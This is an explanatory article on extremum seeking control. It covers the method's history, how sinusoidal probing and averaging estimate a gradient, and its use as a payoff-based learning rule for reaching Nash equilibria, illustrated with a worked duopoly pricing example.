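# Extremum seeking as a way of learning in games and of optimising with many agents

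## Learning in a game from one's own payoff alone

Extremum seeking is a control method for optimising a quantity that one can measure but cannot write down as a formula. The user varies an input slightly, measures how the result responds, and moves the input in the direction that improves the result. Engineers developed the method for single machines and processes. Since about 2010, control theorists have also studied it as a learning rule for games, in which several decision-makers each have their own aim and affect one another's results.

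Suppose two firms sell competing products. Each sets a price and sees only its own profit at the end of the day. Neither knows the rival's unit cost or has a formula for how customers divide between the products. If a firm's profit drops after it raises its price, the new price may be too high, or the rival may have cut its price on the same day. How can either firm find a good price from its own profit alone, and will the prices settle if both firms keep adjusting?

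Game theorists describe such a situation by listing the players, the actions open to each, and a cost for each player that depends on everyone's actions. Write x_i for the action of player i, x_−i for the actions of all the others, and J_i(x_i, x_−i) for player i's cost. Every player wants a low cost, and a profit counts as a negative cost. When the actions are real numbers, such as prices, the game is continuous. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions x* at which no player can lower its own cost by changing its own action alone:

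J_i(x_i*, x_−i*) ≤ J_i(x_i, x_−i*) for every player i and every action x_i.

The Nash equilibrium is named after the mathematician John Nash. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had built a theory of two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951), Nash studied games with any number of players who make no binding agreements.

### The duopoly and its equilibrium

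The stock example in this field is a market with two firms, a duopoly. Frihauf, Krstić and Başar (2012), in *Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Noncooperative Games*, analysed it, and Tang, Javed and colleagues (2024), in *Deception in Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, returned to it. Customers prefer the product of firm 1 as long as it does not cost too much more than the product of firm 2. If x₁ and x₂ are the prices, the firms sell

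s₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/p and s₁ = S − s₂.

Here S is the total demand, which stays constant, and p measures the preference for firm 1. With S = 100 and p = 0.2, every unit of price difference sends five customers to firm 2. Both firms have a marginal cost of 30, the cost of making one more unit. (The model makes sense only while firm 1 charges between 0 and 20 more than firm 2. Outside that band one of the two sales figures turns negative.)

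Firm 1 earns (100 − 5(x₁ − x₂))(x₁ − 30). The derivative of this profit with respect to x₁ is 250 + 5x₂ − 10x₁, and setting it to zero gives the best price for firm 1 against any price of the rival. Firm 2 earns 5(x₁ − x₂)(x₂ − 30), and the same step gives its best price:

x₁ = (x₂ + 50)/2 and x₂ = (x₁ + 30)/2.

These two lines are the firms' reaction curves, which show each firm's best action as a function of the other's. Both equations hold at a Nash equilibrium, so the equilibrium lies where the lines cross, at x₁ = 43.33 and x₂ = 36.67. Firm 1 then sells about 67 units and earns about 889, while Firm 2 sells about 33 and earns about 222.

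Tang and colleagues' general formula for the first price also gives 43.33, though a figure caption in their paper lists 50. The caption must be wrong, since firm 1 would earn only about 667 by charging 50 when its rival charges 36.67.

An equilibrium need not be good for the players as a group. If both firms added 10 to their equilibrium prices, nobody would switch product, and their profits would rise to about 1,556 and 556. But each firm would then gain by undercutting the other, so those prices would not last without an agreement.

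The same calculation works for any two-player game in which each payoff is quadratic and concave in the player's own action, meaning that it has a single peak there. In *Nash Equilibrium Seeking for Noncooperative Duopoly Games via Event-Triggered Control*, Rodrigues, Oliveira and colleagues (2024) set the derivative of each player's payoff with respect to that player's own action to zero and solve the two resulting linear equations, which have exactly one solution if their matrix of coefficients is invertible. *Robust equilibria in continuous games* (2025) notes that a game without concavity may have no Nash equilibrium. For example, suppose two players each choose a position on the interval from −1 to 1, and one wants to be as close as possible to the other, who wants to be as far away as possible. Whatever positions they take, one of them would rather move.

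### Rules for players who know the model

In *A Survey on Noncooperative Games and Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, Yi, Lei and colleagues divide methods for reaching an equilibrium into those that use best responses and those that use gradients. Both kinds were used for games decades before extremum seeking was, and both solve the duopoly easily if the firms have enough information.

In best response, the more direct method, a firm observes its rival's current price and sets the price given by its own reaction curve. Suppose firm 2 starts by charging 30. Firm 1 responds with 40, firm 2 moves to 35, firm 1 to 42.5, and firm 2 to 36.25. Each new price is half as far from its equilibrium value as the rival's price was, so the error falls to a quarter each time both firms have moved. On its fourth move firm 1 charges 43.28, about 0.05 below its equilibrium price.

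Li and Başar (1987), in *Distributed Algorithms for the Computation of Noncooperative Equilibria*, studied this alternation for a broad class of games with convex costs, where each player's cost has a single lowest point in that player's own action. They called an equilibrium stable if the alternation reaches it from every starting point, and locally stable if it does so from every point nearby. Their main condition is that a round trip, from one player's action through the other's response and back, brings any two starting points closer together by at least some fixed factor. In the duopoly that factor is the quarter just found. With two players, the result still holds if a firm responds to a price that is several rounds old, provided the delay has a limit. Li and Başar also gave a version in which players stop short of the exact best response, which they thought was closer to what real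 decision-makers do.

The players in this scheme never disclose their cost functions to each other, but they must announce their tentative decisions, and each must know its own cost function to minimise it. Firm 1 must therefore know both its rival's price and the demand model.

In fictitious play, which G. W. Brown proposed in 1951, a player responds to all of its rival's past actions instead of only the latest one. It chooses its best response as if the rival were drawing at random from that record. In the duopoly each firm's profit is linear in the other's price, so only the average past price matters. Averaging makes the process slow here. The error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, whereas best response divides it by four every round. *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (2025) builds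 on Brown's rule and covers a case in which agents do not know their reward functions and receive only their own rewards, but still observe the others' actions.

Gradient methods take small steps where best response takes jumps. Collect each player's derivative of its own cost with respect to its own action into one vector, the pseudogradient G(x). For the duopoly it is

G(x) = (10x₁ − 5x₂ − 250, 10x₂ − 5x₁ − 150).

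G is called a pseudo-gradient because its entries come from different cost functions, so it need not be the gradient of any function. In gradient play, every player moves against its own entry of G, dx_i/dt = −k ∂J_i/∂x_i, where the gain k sets the speed. If both firms start at 30, firm 1 begins to raise its price at once, while firm 2 has no reason to change its price until firm 1 has done so. Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965) laid the foundation for methods of this kind. His players, too, need the cost formula and the others' current actions to calculate the slope.

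Gradient play does not settle in every game. One class in which it does consists of the strongly monotone games, where some number κ above zero satisfies

(G(x) − G(y))·(x − y) ≥ κ|x − y|² for all x and y.

Let y be the equilibrium, where G is zero. The inequality then implies that the players' joint motion, −kG(x), has a component towards y of at least kκ times the remaining distance, so the distance shrinks at least as fast as e^(−kκt). The duopoly is strongly monotone with κ = 5.

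It is also a potential game, which means that one common function P records every player's change in cost when that player alone changes its action. Here

P(x) = 5x₁² + 5x₂² − 5x₁x₂ − 250x₁ − 150x₂,

and differentiating P with respect to each price gives back the two entries of G. Gradient play then amounts to a single descent on P, even though neither firm is trying to minimise it. Engineers sometimes choose costs so as to obtain this structure. Williams and Deshmukh, in *Potential Games on Cubic Splines for Multi-Agent Motion Planning of Autonomous Agents*, do so for self-interested agents planning their paths, because a potential game reaches an equilibrium even when each agent improves its own plan short-sightedly.

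Neither property implies the other. Suppose two players share the cost (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₁² − 1)². This cost is a potential, but the game has two equilibria, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and where gradient play ends depends on where it starts. The pseudogradient G is also zero at (0, 0), where player 1 can lower the cost by moving in either direction, so a zero of G is not always an equilibrium.

The game with J₁ = ½x₁² + 2x₁x₂ and J₂ = ½x₂² − 2x₁x₂ shows the reverse case. It is strongly monotone with κ = 1 and has no potential. Gradient play spirals into the equilibrium at (0, 0), but best response diverges. Starting from x₂ = 1, the players move to x₁ = −2, then x₂ = −4, then x₁ = 8, and so on. When the two cross terms have opposite signs, as here, Rosen's condition can hold where Li and Başar's fails. Li and Başar judged Rosen's condition the more restrictive for quadratic games in which each player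 chooses one number. This is true when the cross terms have the same sign, as in the duopoly, but not in general.

### Payoff-based learning and what counts as success

In payoff-based learning, a firm sees its own price and profit but has no demand model, no formula for its profit and no view of its rival's price. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) similarly defines it as a setting in which each player knows the value of its cost at every step, but not the joint action that produced it or the cost in closed form. Krilašević and Grammatico (2023) note the practical advantage that agents need no dedicated communication network. They add that many payoff-based algorithms are for games with finitely many actions, which excludes a freely adjustable price. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) assumes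 even less information. A player learns only which of two actions was better, not by how much, and the comparison may be wrong.

The loss of information is serious because one profit figure does not show how profit changes with price, and comparing two figures can mislead. Suppose firm 1 charges 40 and firm 2 charges 35, so that firm 1 earns 750. The next day firm 1 raises its price to 41 while firm 2 drops to 34, and firm 1 earns 715. Firm 1's profit fell because of the rival's price cut, since 41 earns more than 40 against either of the rival's prices. To learn this, the firm has to separate the effect of its own change from the effect of the rival's. Extremum seeking does this by varying each player's action slightly at a different frequency.

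Players who measure only their own payoffs get a weaker guarantee of convergence. In *Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Infinitely-Many Players*, Frihauf, Krstić and Başar (2011) state that this restriction limits their proof to local or, at best, semi-global convergence. One-line equations are enough to show exactly what these terms mean. Let e be the error, the gap between a player's action and its equilibrium value.

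If de/dt = −e, the error shrinks to zero from any starting point, so the equilibrium is globally stable. If de/dt = −e + e³, the equilibrium is only locally stable, because the error shrinks to zero when it starts between −1 and 1 but grows without limit when it starts beyond −1 or 1. A local theorem often doesn't give the size of the safe range, so a firm may not know whether its current price is inside it.

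Practical stability means that the error settles close to zero, and that tuning can bring it as close as desired. Under de/dt = −e + ε, for example, the error settles at ε, which can be made small by tuning. A player who never stops experimenting can hope for little more, because the experiments keep its action moving. Under the standard theorem, even a single agent is guaranteed only to reach a neighbourhood of the optimum, which suitable tuning makes arbitrarily small, as Oliveira (2026) recounts in *Extremum Seeking Control*.

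Semi-global stability lies between local and global stability. Under de/dt = −e + εe³, e returns to zero from any starting point between −1/√ε and 1/√ε. A small enough ε covers any bounded set of starting points, but no positive ε covers them all. Semi-global practical stability means that for any bounded set of starting points and any tolerance, some tuning brings the players from anywhere in the set to within that tolerance of the equilibrium. The tuning depends on both the set and the tolerance, so a player who later wants a wider range or a finer result may have to tune again.

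The theorem of Rodrigues and colleagues for two players with quadratic payoffs is local and practical in these senses. It bounds the distance from equilibrium by the sum of a term that decays exponentially and a term that remains but shrinks as the players make their experiments smaller and faster.

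## One agent probing for an optimum, 1922 to 2006

If firm 2 never changed its price, firm 1 would be the only decision-maker in a fixed environment. Engineers first developed extremum seeking for this case. In the standard scheme for games, each player runs its own copy of the one-player rule.

### Trams, engines and an early objection

In 1922 the French engineer Maurice LeBlanc described a way to power a tram from an overhead line without touching the line. The tram drew the most power when its circuit was in resonance, but the air gap between line and tram kept changing, which changed the inductance needed for resonance. LeBlanc proposed a mechanism that would keep adjusting an inductance on the tram to hold the power at its maximum. Tan, Moase and colleagues note in *Extremum Seeking From 1922 To 2010* that LeBlanc gave no analysis or practical test, and that perhaps nobody ever built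 the device. Its design already combined a sinusoidal variation of the input with an integrator that adds up the resulting corrections, which are the two main parts of the modern method.

Russian engineers worked on the method during the Second World War. In 1951 Draper and Li published what was probably the first account in English. They adjusted the ignition timing of an internal combustion engine to maximise its power. Many variants followed in the 1950s and 1960s, under names such as "hill-climbing systems" and "optimalizing control", but engineers mostly studied how each one performed on a particular machine. A few partial analyses appeared, including work by S. M. Meerkov in 1967 that used averaging. Users generally knew that the method often worked but could not say under what conditions.

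Oliveira recounts in *Extremum Seeking Control* that a 1958 paper in the *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* predicted that extremum seeking would become impractically slow for systems with many adjustable parameters and several time lags, and that adaptive controllers would instead need more and more accurate models. Oliveira replies that industry still uses extremum seeking because it needs so little prior knowledge, and that researchers have since found ways to handle many inputs and delays. This reply answers the prediction about models better than the complaint about speed, because the later proofs also require slow learning.

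### How a small oscillation measures a slope

Let J(x) be the cost of playing x, and suppose for now that the cost responds to x at once. The agent keeps a current guess u of the best action. It adds a probing signal, so that the action it plays is

x = u + a sin ωt,

and it updates the guess by

du/dt = −(2k/a) J(x) sin ωt.

The agent can calculate the right-hand side because it measures J(x) and generates the sine itself. If the cost rises with x near the current guess, the measured cost is higher when the sine is positive than when it is negative. The product J(x) sin ωt is then positive on average, and the minus sign moves u down. If the cost falls with x, the product is negative on average and u moves up. Multiplying the measured cost by the probing signal is called demodulation.

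A Taylor series shows how fast u moves. Expanding J around u and multiplying by (2/a) sin ωt gives

(2/a) J(x) sin ωt = (2/a) J(u) sin ωt + 2J′(u) sin² ωt + aJ″(u) sin³ ωt + …

Now take the mean over one period, 2π/ω, while treating u as constant. The sine and its cube are positive as much as they are negative, so both have mean zero. The squared sine has mean ½. Only the slope term is left, and on average

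du/dt = −kJ′(u).

The agent therefore descends the gradient of a function it does not know. It only needs to know whether it is looking for a minimum or a maximum, since that determines the sign of the update.

The cost J(x) = (x − 2)² allows a check without any approximation. Write e = u − 2 for the error of the guess. Then

(2/a)(e + a sin ωt)² sin ωt = (2e²/a) sin ωt + 4e sin² ωt + 2a sin³ ωt.

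The mean of the right-hand side is 2e, which equals J′(u) exactly for any a. The averaged error satisfies de/dt = −2ke, so it shrinks as exp(−2kt). With k = 0.1 and a first guess of 5, the averaged error falls from 3 to about 0.41 after 10 units of time and to about 0.05 after 20.

The actual guess does not follow this smooth curve exactly. If a = 0.5 and ω = 100, the first term on the right starts out as an oscillation of size 36, while the slope the agent wants to measure is only 6. But the oscillation reverses so quickly that it makes u ripple by only about 0.1 × 36/100 = 0.036 to either side of its average path. Even when u has settled at 2, the action x keeps swinging between 1.5 and 2.5, which adds a²/2 = 0.125 to the agent's average cost for as long as it keeps probing.

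Treating u as constant during a period is the step that needs a proof, and averaging theory supplies one. In a single period u moves by an amount proportional to k/ω, so the mistake made by freezing it is of the order of (k/ω)². The number of periods needed to reach the optimum grows in proportion to ω/k. The mistakes therefore add up to something of the order of k/ω, which a high enough frequency makes as small as desired. For a quadratic cost with its minimum at x*, the result that Oliveira gives becomes, in the present notation,

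|x(t) − x*| ≤ |x(0) − x*| e^(−kJ″t) + O(1/ω) + O(a),

provided that ω is large enough and the first guess is close enough to x*. The symbol O(a) stands for a quantity no larger than some fixed multiple of a.

### The bias from a finite amplitude

Most cost functions are not quadratic, and for them the measured slope is slightly wrong. The next term in the expansion is (a²/3) J‴(u) sin⁴ ωt. The fourth power of the sine has mean 3/8, so this term adds a²J‴/8 to the slope estimate. The guess comes to rest where the estimate is zero, and not where the true slope is. Near the optimum J′(u) is roughly J″ times the error, which gives a resting point of about

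u − x* ≈ −a²J‴/(8J″).

A positive J‴ means the cost curve bends upwards more sharply to the right of the optimum than to the left. Probes to the right then raise J more than equally long probes to the left, so the guess settles a little to the left of the optimum. Halving the probe amplitude cuts this bias to a quarter.

Tan, Nešić and Mareels (2006), in *On non-local stability properties of extremum seeking control*, worked through an example in which the bias turns out to be useful. Written as a cost, their function is

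J(x) = x⁴ − (80/3)x³ − 2x² + 80x − 1.

J has a deep minimum at x = 20 and a shallow one at x = −1, with a hump between them at x = 1. At the deep minimum J‴ is 320 and J″ is 1,596, so the formula gives a shift of about −0.025a². In size, the shift is only 0.00025 for a = 0.1 and 0.11 for a = 2.1.

The amplitude matters much more for a guess that starts on the wrong side of the hump. Such a guess gets stuck near −1 with a = 0.1, but with a = 2.1 the averaged guess gets close to 20 from every starting point. Between the shallow minimum and the hump, the true slope is never more than about 80, and it pushes the guess back to the left. The term a²J‴/8 is about −20a² there, so it is larger in size than the true slope once a exceeds roughly 2. In effect, the agent probes too widely to detect the small dip. Tan and co-authors suggested starting with a large amplitude and shrinking it slowly, as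 in simulated annealing, an optimisation method that reduces its random jumps over time. Nešić's overview, also entitled *Extremum Seeking Control*, describes a later scheme that does this. Escape is not guaranteed for small amplitudes, and an agent that does not know its cost function cannot tell in advance how large an amplitude it needs.

Shrinking the probe's amplitude can also remove the bias, but a smaller probe produces a smaller response, so the usual rule loses its signal. Yilmaz, Diagne and Krstic (2024) let the probe decay exponentially while the signal used for demodulation grows exponentially. The agent then converges to the optimum itself, without lasting oscillation. The growing demodulation signal would also amplify any measurement noise.

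### Choosing the amplitude, frequency and gain

A large probing amplitude a increases the bias and the lasting loss of performance from probing, but a small one makes the response hard to distinguish from noise. The update multiplies the measured cost by 2k/a, so halving a doubles the effect of any measurement error on the guess.

Near the optimum the error shrinks at the rate kJ″, so learning is faster with a larger gain k or a more sharply curved cost. The agent cannot know the curvature before it starts. The gain must also be small enough that u moves only a little in one period, and the frequency ω must be high compared with the speed of learning. If the cost responds to the action at once, the averaging argument puts no upper limit on ω.

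The probing signal need not be a sine. Nešić reports that for a cost without dynamics, the speed of convergence is proportional to the power of the probing signal, so a square wave gives the fastest convergence of all signals with a given amplitude and frequency. Because a square wave is always at +a or −a, its mean square is a², twice that of a sine, and convergence is twice as fast if the agent leaves the multiplier 2k/a unchanged. However, the same calculation for a square wave gives a bias of about −a²J‴/(6J″), which puts the resting point a third further from the optimum than with a sine.

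Many designs add two filters. A high-pass filter subtracts a running average from the measured cost, so that only the recent variation goes into the multiplication. Without this filter, adding a constant 1,000 to the cost (x − 2)² above would leave the optimum and the average motion of u unchanged, but would add an oscillation of size 2k × 1,000/a = 400 to the update. With ω = 100, this would make u ripple by 4 to either side, more than the distance it has to travel. A firm with large fixed costs would have this problem. The high-pass filter prevents it by removing the constant. A low-pass filter smooths out fast variations, such as measurement noise or the ripple left over after demodulation.

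Neither filter is necessary for convergence. Tan, Nešić and Mareels proved their main result for a loop with only the probe, the multiplication and the integrator. The filters also shift the phase of signals passing through them, so a badly chosen filter can spoil the match between the probe and the response.

An outside disturbance affects the search only to the extent that it correlates with the probe. The survey by Tan and colleagues gives the example of a system whose output has a sharp corner at its peak, where the slope does not exist. The search worked despite the corner, because demodulation measures the slope averaged over a width of about a, and this average exists even where the slope itself does not. They probed at frequency 1 with an amplitude of 0.1 and added a disturbance, sin 3πt, about as large as the output itself. The disturbance had minimal effect, because the product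 of two sines with different frequencies has a long-run mean of zero. This property also lets several players probe at once, if each uses a different frequency.

### When the system takes time to respond

An engine takes time to reach its new power output after the ignition timing changes. Engineers call the system under control the plant, and write its internal state as z. The agent's action x drives the plant through dz/dt = f(z, x), and the agent measures the cost y = h(z). If the agent held x constant, the state would settle at some value l(x). The agent tries to minimise the settled cost, J(x) = h(l(x)), but never measures it directly because its probing keeps the plant in motion.

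Krstic and Wang gave the first stability proof for an extremum seeking loop with a general nonlinear plant in *Design and stability analysis of extremum seeking feedback for general nonlinear systems* (1997). Earlier results had described the plant as a fixed curve, at most combined with linear dynamics. The journal version, *Stability of extremum seeking feedback for general nonlinear dynamic systems* (2000), became the starting point of the modern theory. By the survey's Google Scholar count, more work on extremum seeking appeared between 2000 and 2009 than in all earlier years.

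Their loop includes both filters. Chioua, Srinivasan and colleagues (2007), in *Effect of Excitation Frequency in Perturbation-Based Extremum Seeking Methods*, restate its equations, which for a cost are

dη/dt = −ω_h η + ω_h y,

dξ/dt = −ω_l ξ + ω_l (y − η) a sin ωt,

du/dt = −kξ.

Here η is the running average of the measured cost, y − η is the output of the high-pass filter, and ξ is the smoothed slope estimate. The constants ω_h and ω_l set the speeds of the two filters. (The multiplier is a instead of 2/a, which only changes the meaning of k.)

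The proof separates three time scales. The plant settles fastest, the probe oscillates more slowly, and the guess and the filters change most slowly of all. Two steps reduce the problem to a simple one:

1. Singular perturbation deals with the plant. Measure time in units of the probe, σ = ωt, so that the plant's equation becomes ω dz/dσ = f(z, x). When ω is small, z changes very quickly on this scale unless f is nearly zero. Setting ω to zero puts the state at its settled value l(x) at every moment, and the measured cost becomes J(x).
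2. Averaging deals with the probe. What remains is a loop with a cost that responds at once, and its mean over a period can replace it, as in the derivation above.

Krstic and Wang showed that the averaged loop has an exponentially stable resting point, offset from the optimum by a bias of −a²J‴/(8J″). They used the averaging theorem to extend this stability to the oscillating loop, then singular perturbation theory to extend it to the loop with the real plant, provided the plant settles exponentially fast for every constant input. If the agent starts close enough to the optimum, it converges exponentially to a neighbourhood of the optimum that suitable tuning can make as small as desired. Their theorem gives no estimate of how close the agent must start.

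A plant limits how fast the probe can be, because singular perturbation needs a probe that is slow compared with the plant. Averaging still needs one that is fast compared with the learning. In the survey's example, the plant responds at a rate of 100 radians per second, the probe runs at 10 radians per second, and the guess moves much more slowly still, with a gain of 0.001. Raising the gain to 0.01 causes small oscillations in the guess because learning is no longer slow enough relative to the probe. At a gain of 0.1, adding both filters reduces the oscillations and leaves the speed of convergence about the same. The cost function has two local optima, and the guess goes to one or the other depending on where it starts.

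Probing too fast for the plant also shifts the point where the search settles. Chioua and colleagues showed that for a general nonlinear plant the error contains a term proportional to ω², which remains even as the amplitude goes to zero. At the optimum, a small constant change of input leaves the settled output unchanged, but an oscillating change may still affect the output. This response lags the probe by about a quarter of a cycle, so most, but not all, of it cancels in the average. The term is absent for plants that consist of linear dynamics and one fixed nonlinear curve in series.

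They simulated a chemical reactor in which the controller adjusts the dilution rate, the rate at which fresh liquid flows through the tank, to produce as much of an intermediate product as possible. The best dilution rate is 24.016 per hour.

| Probing frequency (per hour) | Dilution rate reached (per hour) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 24.019 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 23.875 | −0.141 |
| 1 | 23.324 | −0.692 |
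| 2 | 20.842 | −3.174 |
| 3.16 | 14.585 | −9.431 |

Each doubling of the frequency between 0.5 and 2 multiplies the error by a little under five, slightly more than the factor of four that the leading term alone would give. An agent that probed at the highest frequency would settle at a dilution rate 39 per cent too low and could not detect the mistake from its own slope estimate.

### Starting far from the optimum

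In 2006 Tan, Nešić and Mareels replaced the local guarantee with a semi-global one, under stronger assumptions. The plant must settle from any initial state whenever the input is constant. The settled cost must have a single minimum x*, with J″(x*) > 0, and its slope must point away from the minimum everywhere:

(x − x*) J′(x) > 0 for every x other than x*.

This condition rules out other local minima, but the curve can still be far from quadratic. If the condition holds only within some region, the result holds for that region.

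Once the designer has tuned the loop for a given set of starting points and a tolerance ν, the combined error of the guess and the plant obeys

error(t) ≤ β(error(0), a²δω t) + ν.

The function β falls to zero as its second argument grows. The small number δ sets the gain relative to the frequency. The designer must first choose a and δ small enough, and then choose ω small enough for those values.

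The product a²δω multiplies time in the bound, so reducing a, δ or ω slows the agent down. A wider range of starting points or a finer tolerance generally calls for smaller values of all three. In the notation used above, the gain k equals a²δω/2 when the remaining constant of their rule is 1. If a, δ and ω were all 0.1, then k would be 0.00005, and with J″ = 1 the error would take 20,000 units of time to fall to 37 per cent of its initial value. For a plant that settles in about a second, that is about five and a half hours. These numbers only illustrate the scaling. The theorem establishes that small enough values exist but does not specify them for a given plant, and larger ones may work.

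The simulations used the plant dz/dt = −z + x² + 4x with the cost (z + 4)², which is lowest at x = −2. The guess started at 0 and converged with a = 0.3, δ = 0.5 and ω = 0.5. Doubling a sped up convergence but left the system in a much larger neighbourhood of the optimum. Raising δ from 0.25 to 0.75 also sped up convergence, but the loop became unstable when δ reached about 1.4. Lowering ω to 0.1 slowed convergence but left the system in a smaller neighbourhood.

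The example does not quite satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because its settled cost, (x + 2)⁴, has a second derivative of zero at the optimum. The loop still converges because the probe's finite amplitude adds 3a²(x + 2) to the slope estimate, which supplies the missing curvature.

The 1958 objection is partly right about lags. The plant's slowest response limits ω, which in turn limits the speed of learning. Learning is therefore very slow on a sluggish plant unless the designer adds something to the basic rule, such as a prediction that compensates for a known delay.

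Later work has removed the need to retune for each new range of starting points, at least for some costs. Mimmo, Marconi and Notarstefano (2022), in *Uniform non-convex optimisation via Extremum Seeking*, proved that a scheme with a high-pass filter reaches a neighbourhood of the global minimum from any starting point, even when the cost has other local minima. They assumed that the cost is globally Lipschitz, meaning that a single bound limits its slope everywhere. Even the quadratic (x − 2)² does not meet this condition, since its slope grows without bound. Abdelgalil and Poveda (2024), in *Initialization-Free Lie-Bracket Extremum Seeking in Rn*, observed that practical applications rarely meet such a condition. They used a higher-order form of averaging to prove global practical stability for a variant in which pairs of fast oscillations produce slow motion along the gradient.

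## Several players probing at once: Nash equilibrium seeking from 2010 to 2012

When an agent probes at one frequency, a disturbance at another frequency hardly affects its slope estimate. In a game, each player's probing is a disturbance to the others. Between 2010 and 2012, Frihauf, Krstić and Başar used this separation by frequency to develop a learning rule for games. Each player runs the single-agent rule on its own measured cost, at a frequency that no other player uses.

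In the early 2000s, *Nash solution by extremum seeking control approach* had already proposed a different way to use extremum seeking in games. Its controllers are based on sliding mode, a technique that uses abrupt switching to hold a system on a chosen path. Each player's controller switches according to the gap between the player's cost and a reference signal. Pan and Özgüner extended the idea to dynamic games with linear equations and quadratic costs, where each player's cost follows a falling reference signal until the players reach the equilibrium. Most later work builds on the sinusoidal rule instead.

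### The rule and its average

Player i keeps a guess u_i, adds its own probe and measures its own cost:

x_i = u_i + a_i sin(ω_i t + φ_i),

du_i/dt = −(2k/a_i) J_i(x) sin(ω_i t + φ_i).

The phase φ_i lets players start their sines at different times. The only difference from the single-agent rule is that J_i depends on every player's actions. Frihauf and co-authors multiplied the cost by the probe without dividing by the amplitude, so in their version the learning speed is proportional to a_i².

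Write s_i for sin(ω_i t + φ_i), and suppose that the costs are quadratic. The Taylor expansion of J_i around the guesses then stops at the second order, and the demodulated cost is exactly

(2/a_i) J_i(x) s_i = (2/a_i) J_i(u) s_i
 + (2/a_i) Σ_j a_j (∂J_i/∂x_j) s_j s_i
 + (1/a_i) Σ_j Σ_l a_j a_l (∂²J_i/∂x_j∂x_l) s_j s_l s_i.

The first term has mean zero. In the second, the player's own probe appears squared, with mean ½, while the product of two sines with different frequencies has mean zero. The effects of the rivals' probes, ∂J_i/∂x_j for j other than i, therefore drop out. The third term also has mean zero if the frequencies avoid a few combinations. What remains is

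du_i/dt = −k ∂J_i/∂x_i.

On average, each player descends the slope of its own cost with respect to its own action, so the group follows gradient play. Over many oscillations, a firm can separate the effect of its own price from that of its rival's because only its own price moves in step with its sine wave.

### When frequencies collide

Suppose both firms in the duopoly probe with the same amplitude and the same frequency, and that their sines differ in phase by φ. The product s₁s₂ now has mean ½ cos φ instead of zero, and firm 1's average update becomes

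du₁/dt = −k(∂J₁/∂x₁ + cos φ · ∂J₁/∂x₂),

with the corresponding expression for firm 2. If the sines are in phase, each firm measures what happens to its profit when both prices rise together. Since total demand in the model never falls, both firms gain from a joint increase. The averaged equations are

du₁/dt = k(100 − 5(u₁ − u₂)) and du₂/dt = 5k(u₁ − u₂).

The difference between the prices settles at 10, and both prices then rise forever at a rate of 50k, although real customers would eventually stop buying. Neither firm intends to collude, but each mistakes the benefit of both prices rising together for the benefit of raising its own price alone.

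If the sines are half a cycle apart, each firm measures the effect of raising its price while its rival makes an equal cut. The prices then settle at 37.50 and 32.50, below the equilibrium prices of 43.33 and 36.67, and firm 1 earns about 563 instead of 889. The firms reach the Nash equilibrium only if the sines are exactly a quarter of a cycle apart. Reducing the amplitudes does not help, because the error depends on their ratio, not their size.

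Nearly equal frequencies also cause problems, because the rival's effect cancels only over a full cycle of the phase difference, which takes 2π/|ω₁ − ω₂| units of time. Within each cycle, the rival's effect moves firm 1's guess back and forth by about k|∂J₁/∂x₂|/|ω₁ − ω₂|. At the equilibrium ∂J₁/∂x₂ is −66.7, so with k = 0.01 the guess moves by about 0.02 to either side if the frequencies are 30 apart, and by about 0.67 if they are 1 apart. At a gap of 0.1 the formula gives nearly 7, but the phase difference then drifts about as slowly as the firms learn, so averaging no longer describes the motion.

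The products of three sines require two further exclusions. Such a product can have a nonzero mean if one frequency is the sum of two others or twice another. For quadratic costs, the players' frequencies must therefore satisfy

ω_i ≠ ω_j, 2ω_i ≠ ω_j and ω_i ≠ ω_j + ω_l

for all distinct players i, j and l. If player 1 probes at exactly twice player 2's frequency, for instance, the square of player 2's probe contains an oscillation at player 1's frequency. This shifts player 1's slope estimate by up to (a₂²/4a₁) ∂²J₁/∂x₂², which at least shrinks when both players reduce their amplitudes. The shift disappears if all the phases are zero, since a product of three sines is then an odd function of time. Players without a common clock can't rely on that.

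Cost functions that are not quadratic introduce products of four sines, which cause errors if ω_j = 3ω_i, ω_i = 2ω_j + ω_l or 2ω_i = ω_j + ω_l. With four or more players, errors also arise if ω_i + ω_j = ω_l + ω_m or ω_i = ω_j + ω_l + ω_m. These errors are of order a², no larger than the bias that a finite amplitude causes anyway.

Most of the conditions hold if all frequencies lie strictly between some value and twice that value, because the sum of any two is then higher than every frequency in use. For quadratic costs, the players then only need distinct frequencies. For other costs, equally spaced frequencies such as 30, 40 and 50 are still a poor choice, because they violate the condition 2ω_i ≠ ω_j + ω_l.

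Tang and colleagues also require the frequencies to be rational multiples of a common value. All the sines then share a period, and one can average over it. This condition is unnecessary if one instead averages over an ever longer time.

### The theorem for quadratic games

Quadratic payoffs are a natural place to start. Oliveira, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *Busca do Equilíbrio de Nash em Jogos Não-cooperativos com Atrasos*, give two reasons: such payoffs approximate other smooth payoffs to second order, and one can solve the games by hand. Let

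H_ij = ∂²J_i/∂x_i∂x_j

be the rate at which player i's own slope changes when player j moves. These numbers form the Jacobian matrix H of the pseudogradient. The theorem assumes that every H_ii is positive, so that each player's cost has a single minimum in its own action, and that H is strictly diagonally dominant:

H_ii > Σ_{j≠i} |H_ij| for every player i.

If the frequencies satisfy the three conditions for quadratic costs and are high enough, and the players start close enough to the equilibrium, then

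|x(t) − x*| ≤ M e^(−mt) |x(0) − x*| + O(1/ω + a).

Here ω is the lowest frequency, a is the largest amplitude, and M and m are positive constants. The term of order a arises because the probes keep the actions moving around the guesses, and the term of order 1/ω comes from the ripple in the guesses. With quadratic costs there is no further bias, because the average update is exactly zero at the Nash equilibrium.

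Diagonal dominance means that a player's own action has more influence on its slope than all the others' actions together. If every rival moves by one unit, the player's best action moves by less than one unit. This is enough to make gradient play converge. Let e_i = u_i − x_i* be player i's error, and consider the player whose error is currently the largest in size. Its averaged error follows

de_i/dt = −k(H_ii e_i + Σ_{j≠i} H_ij e_j).

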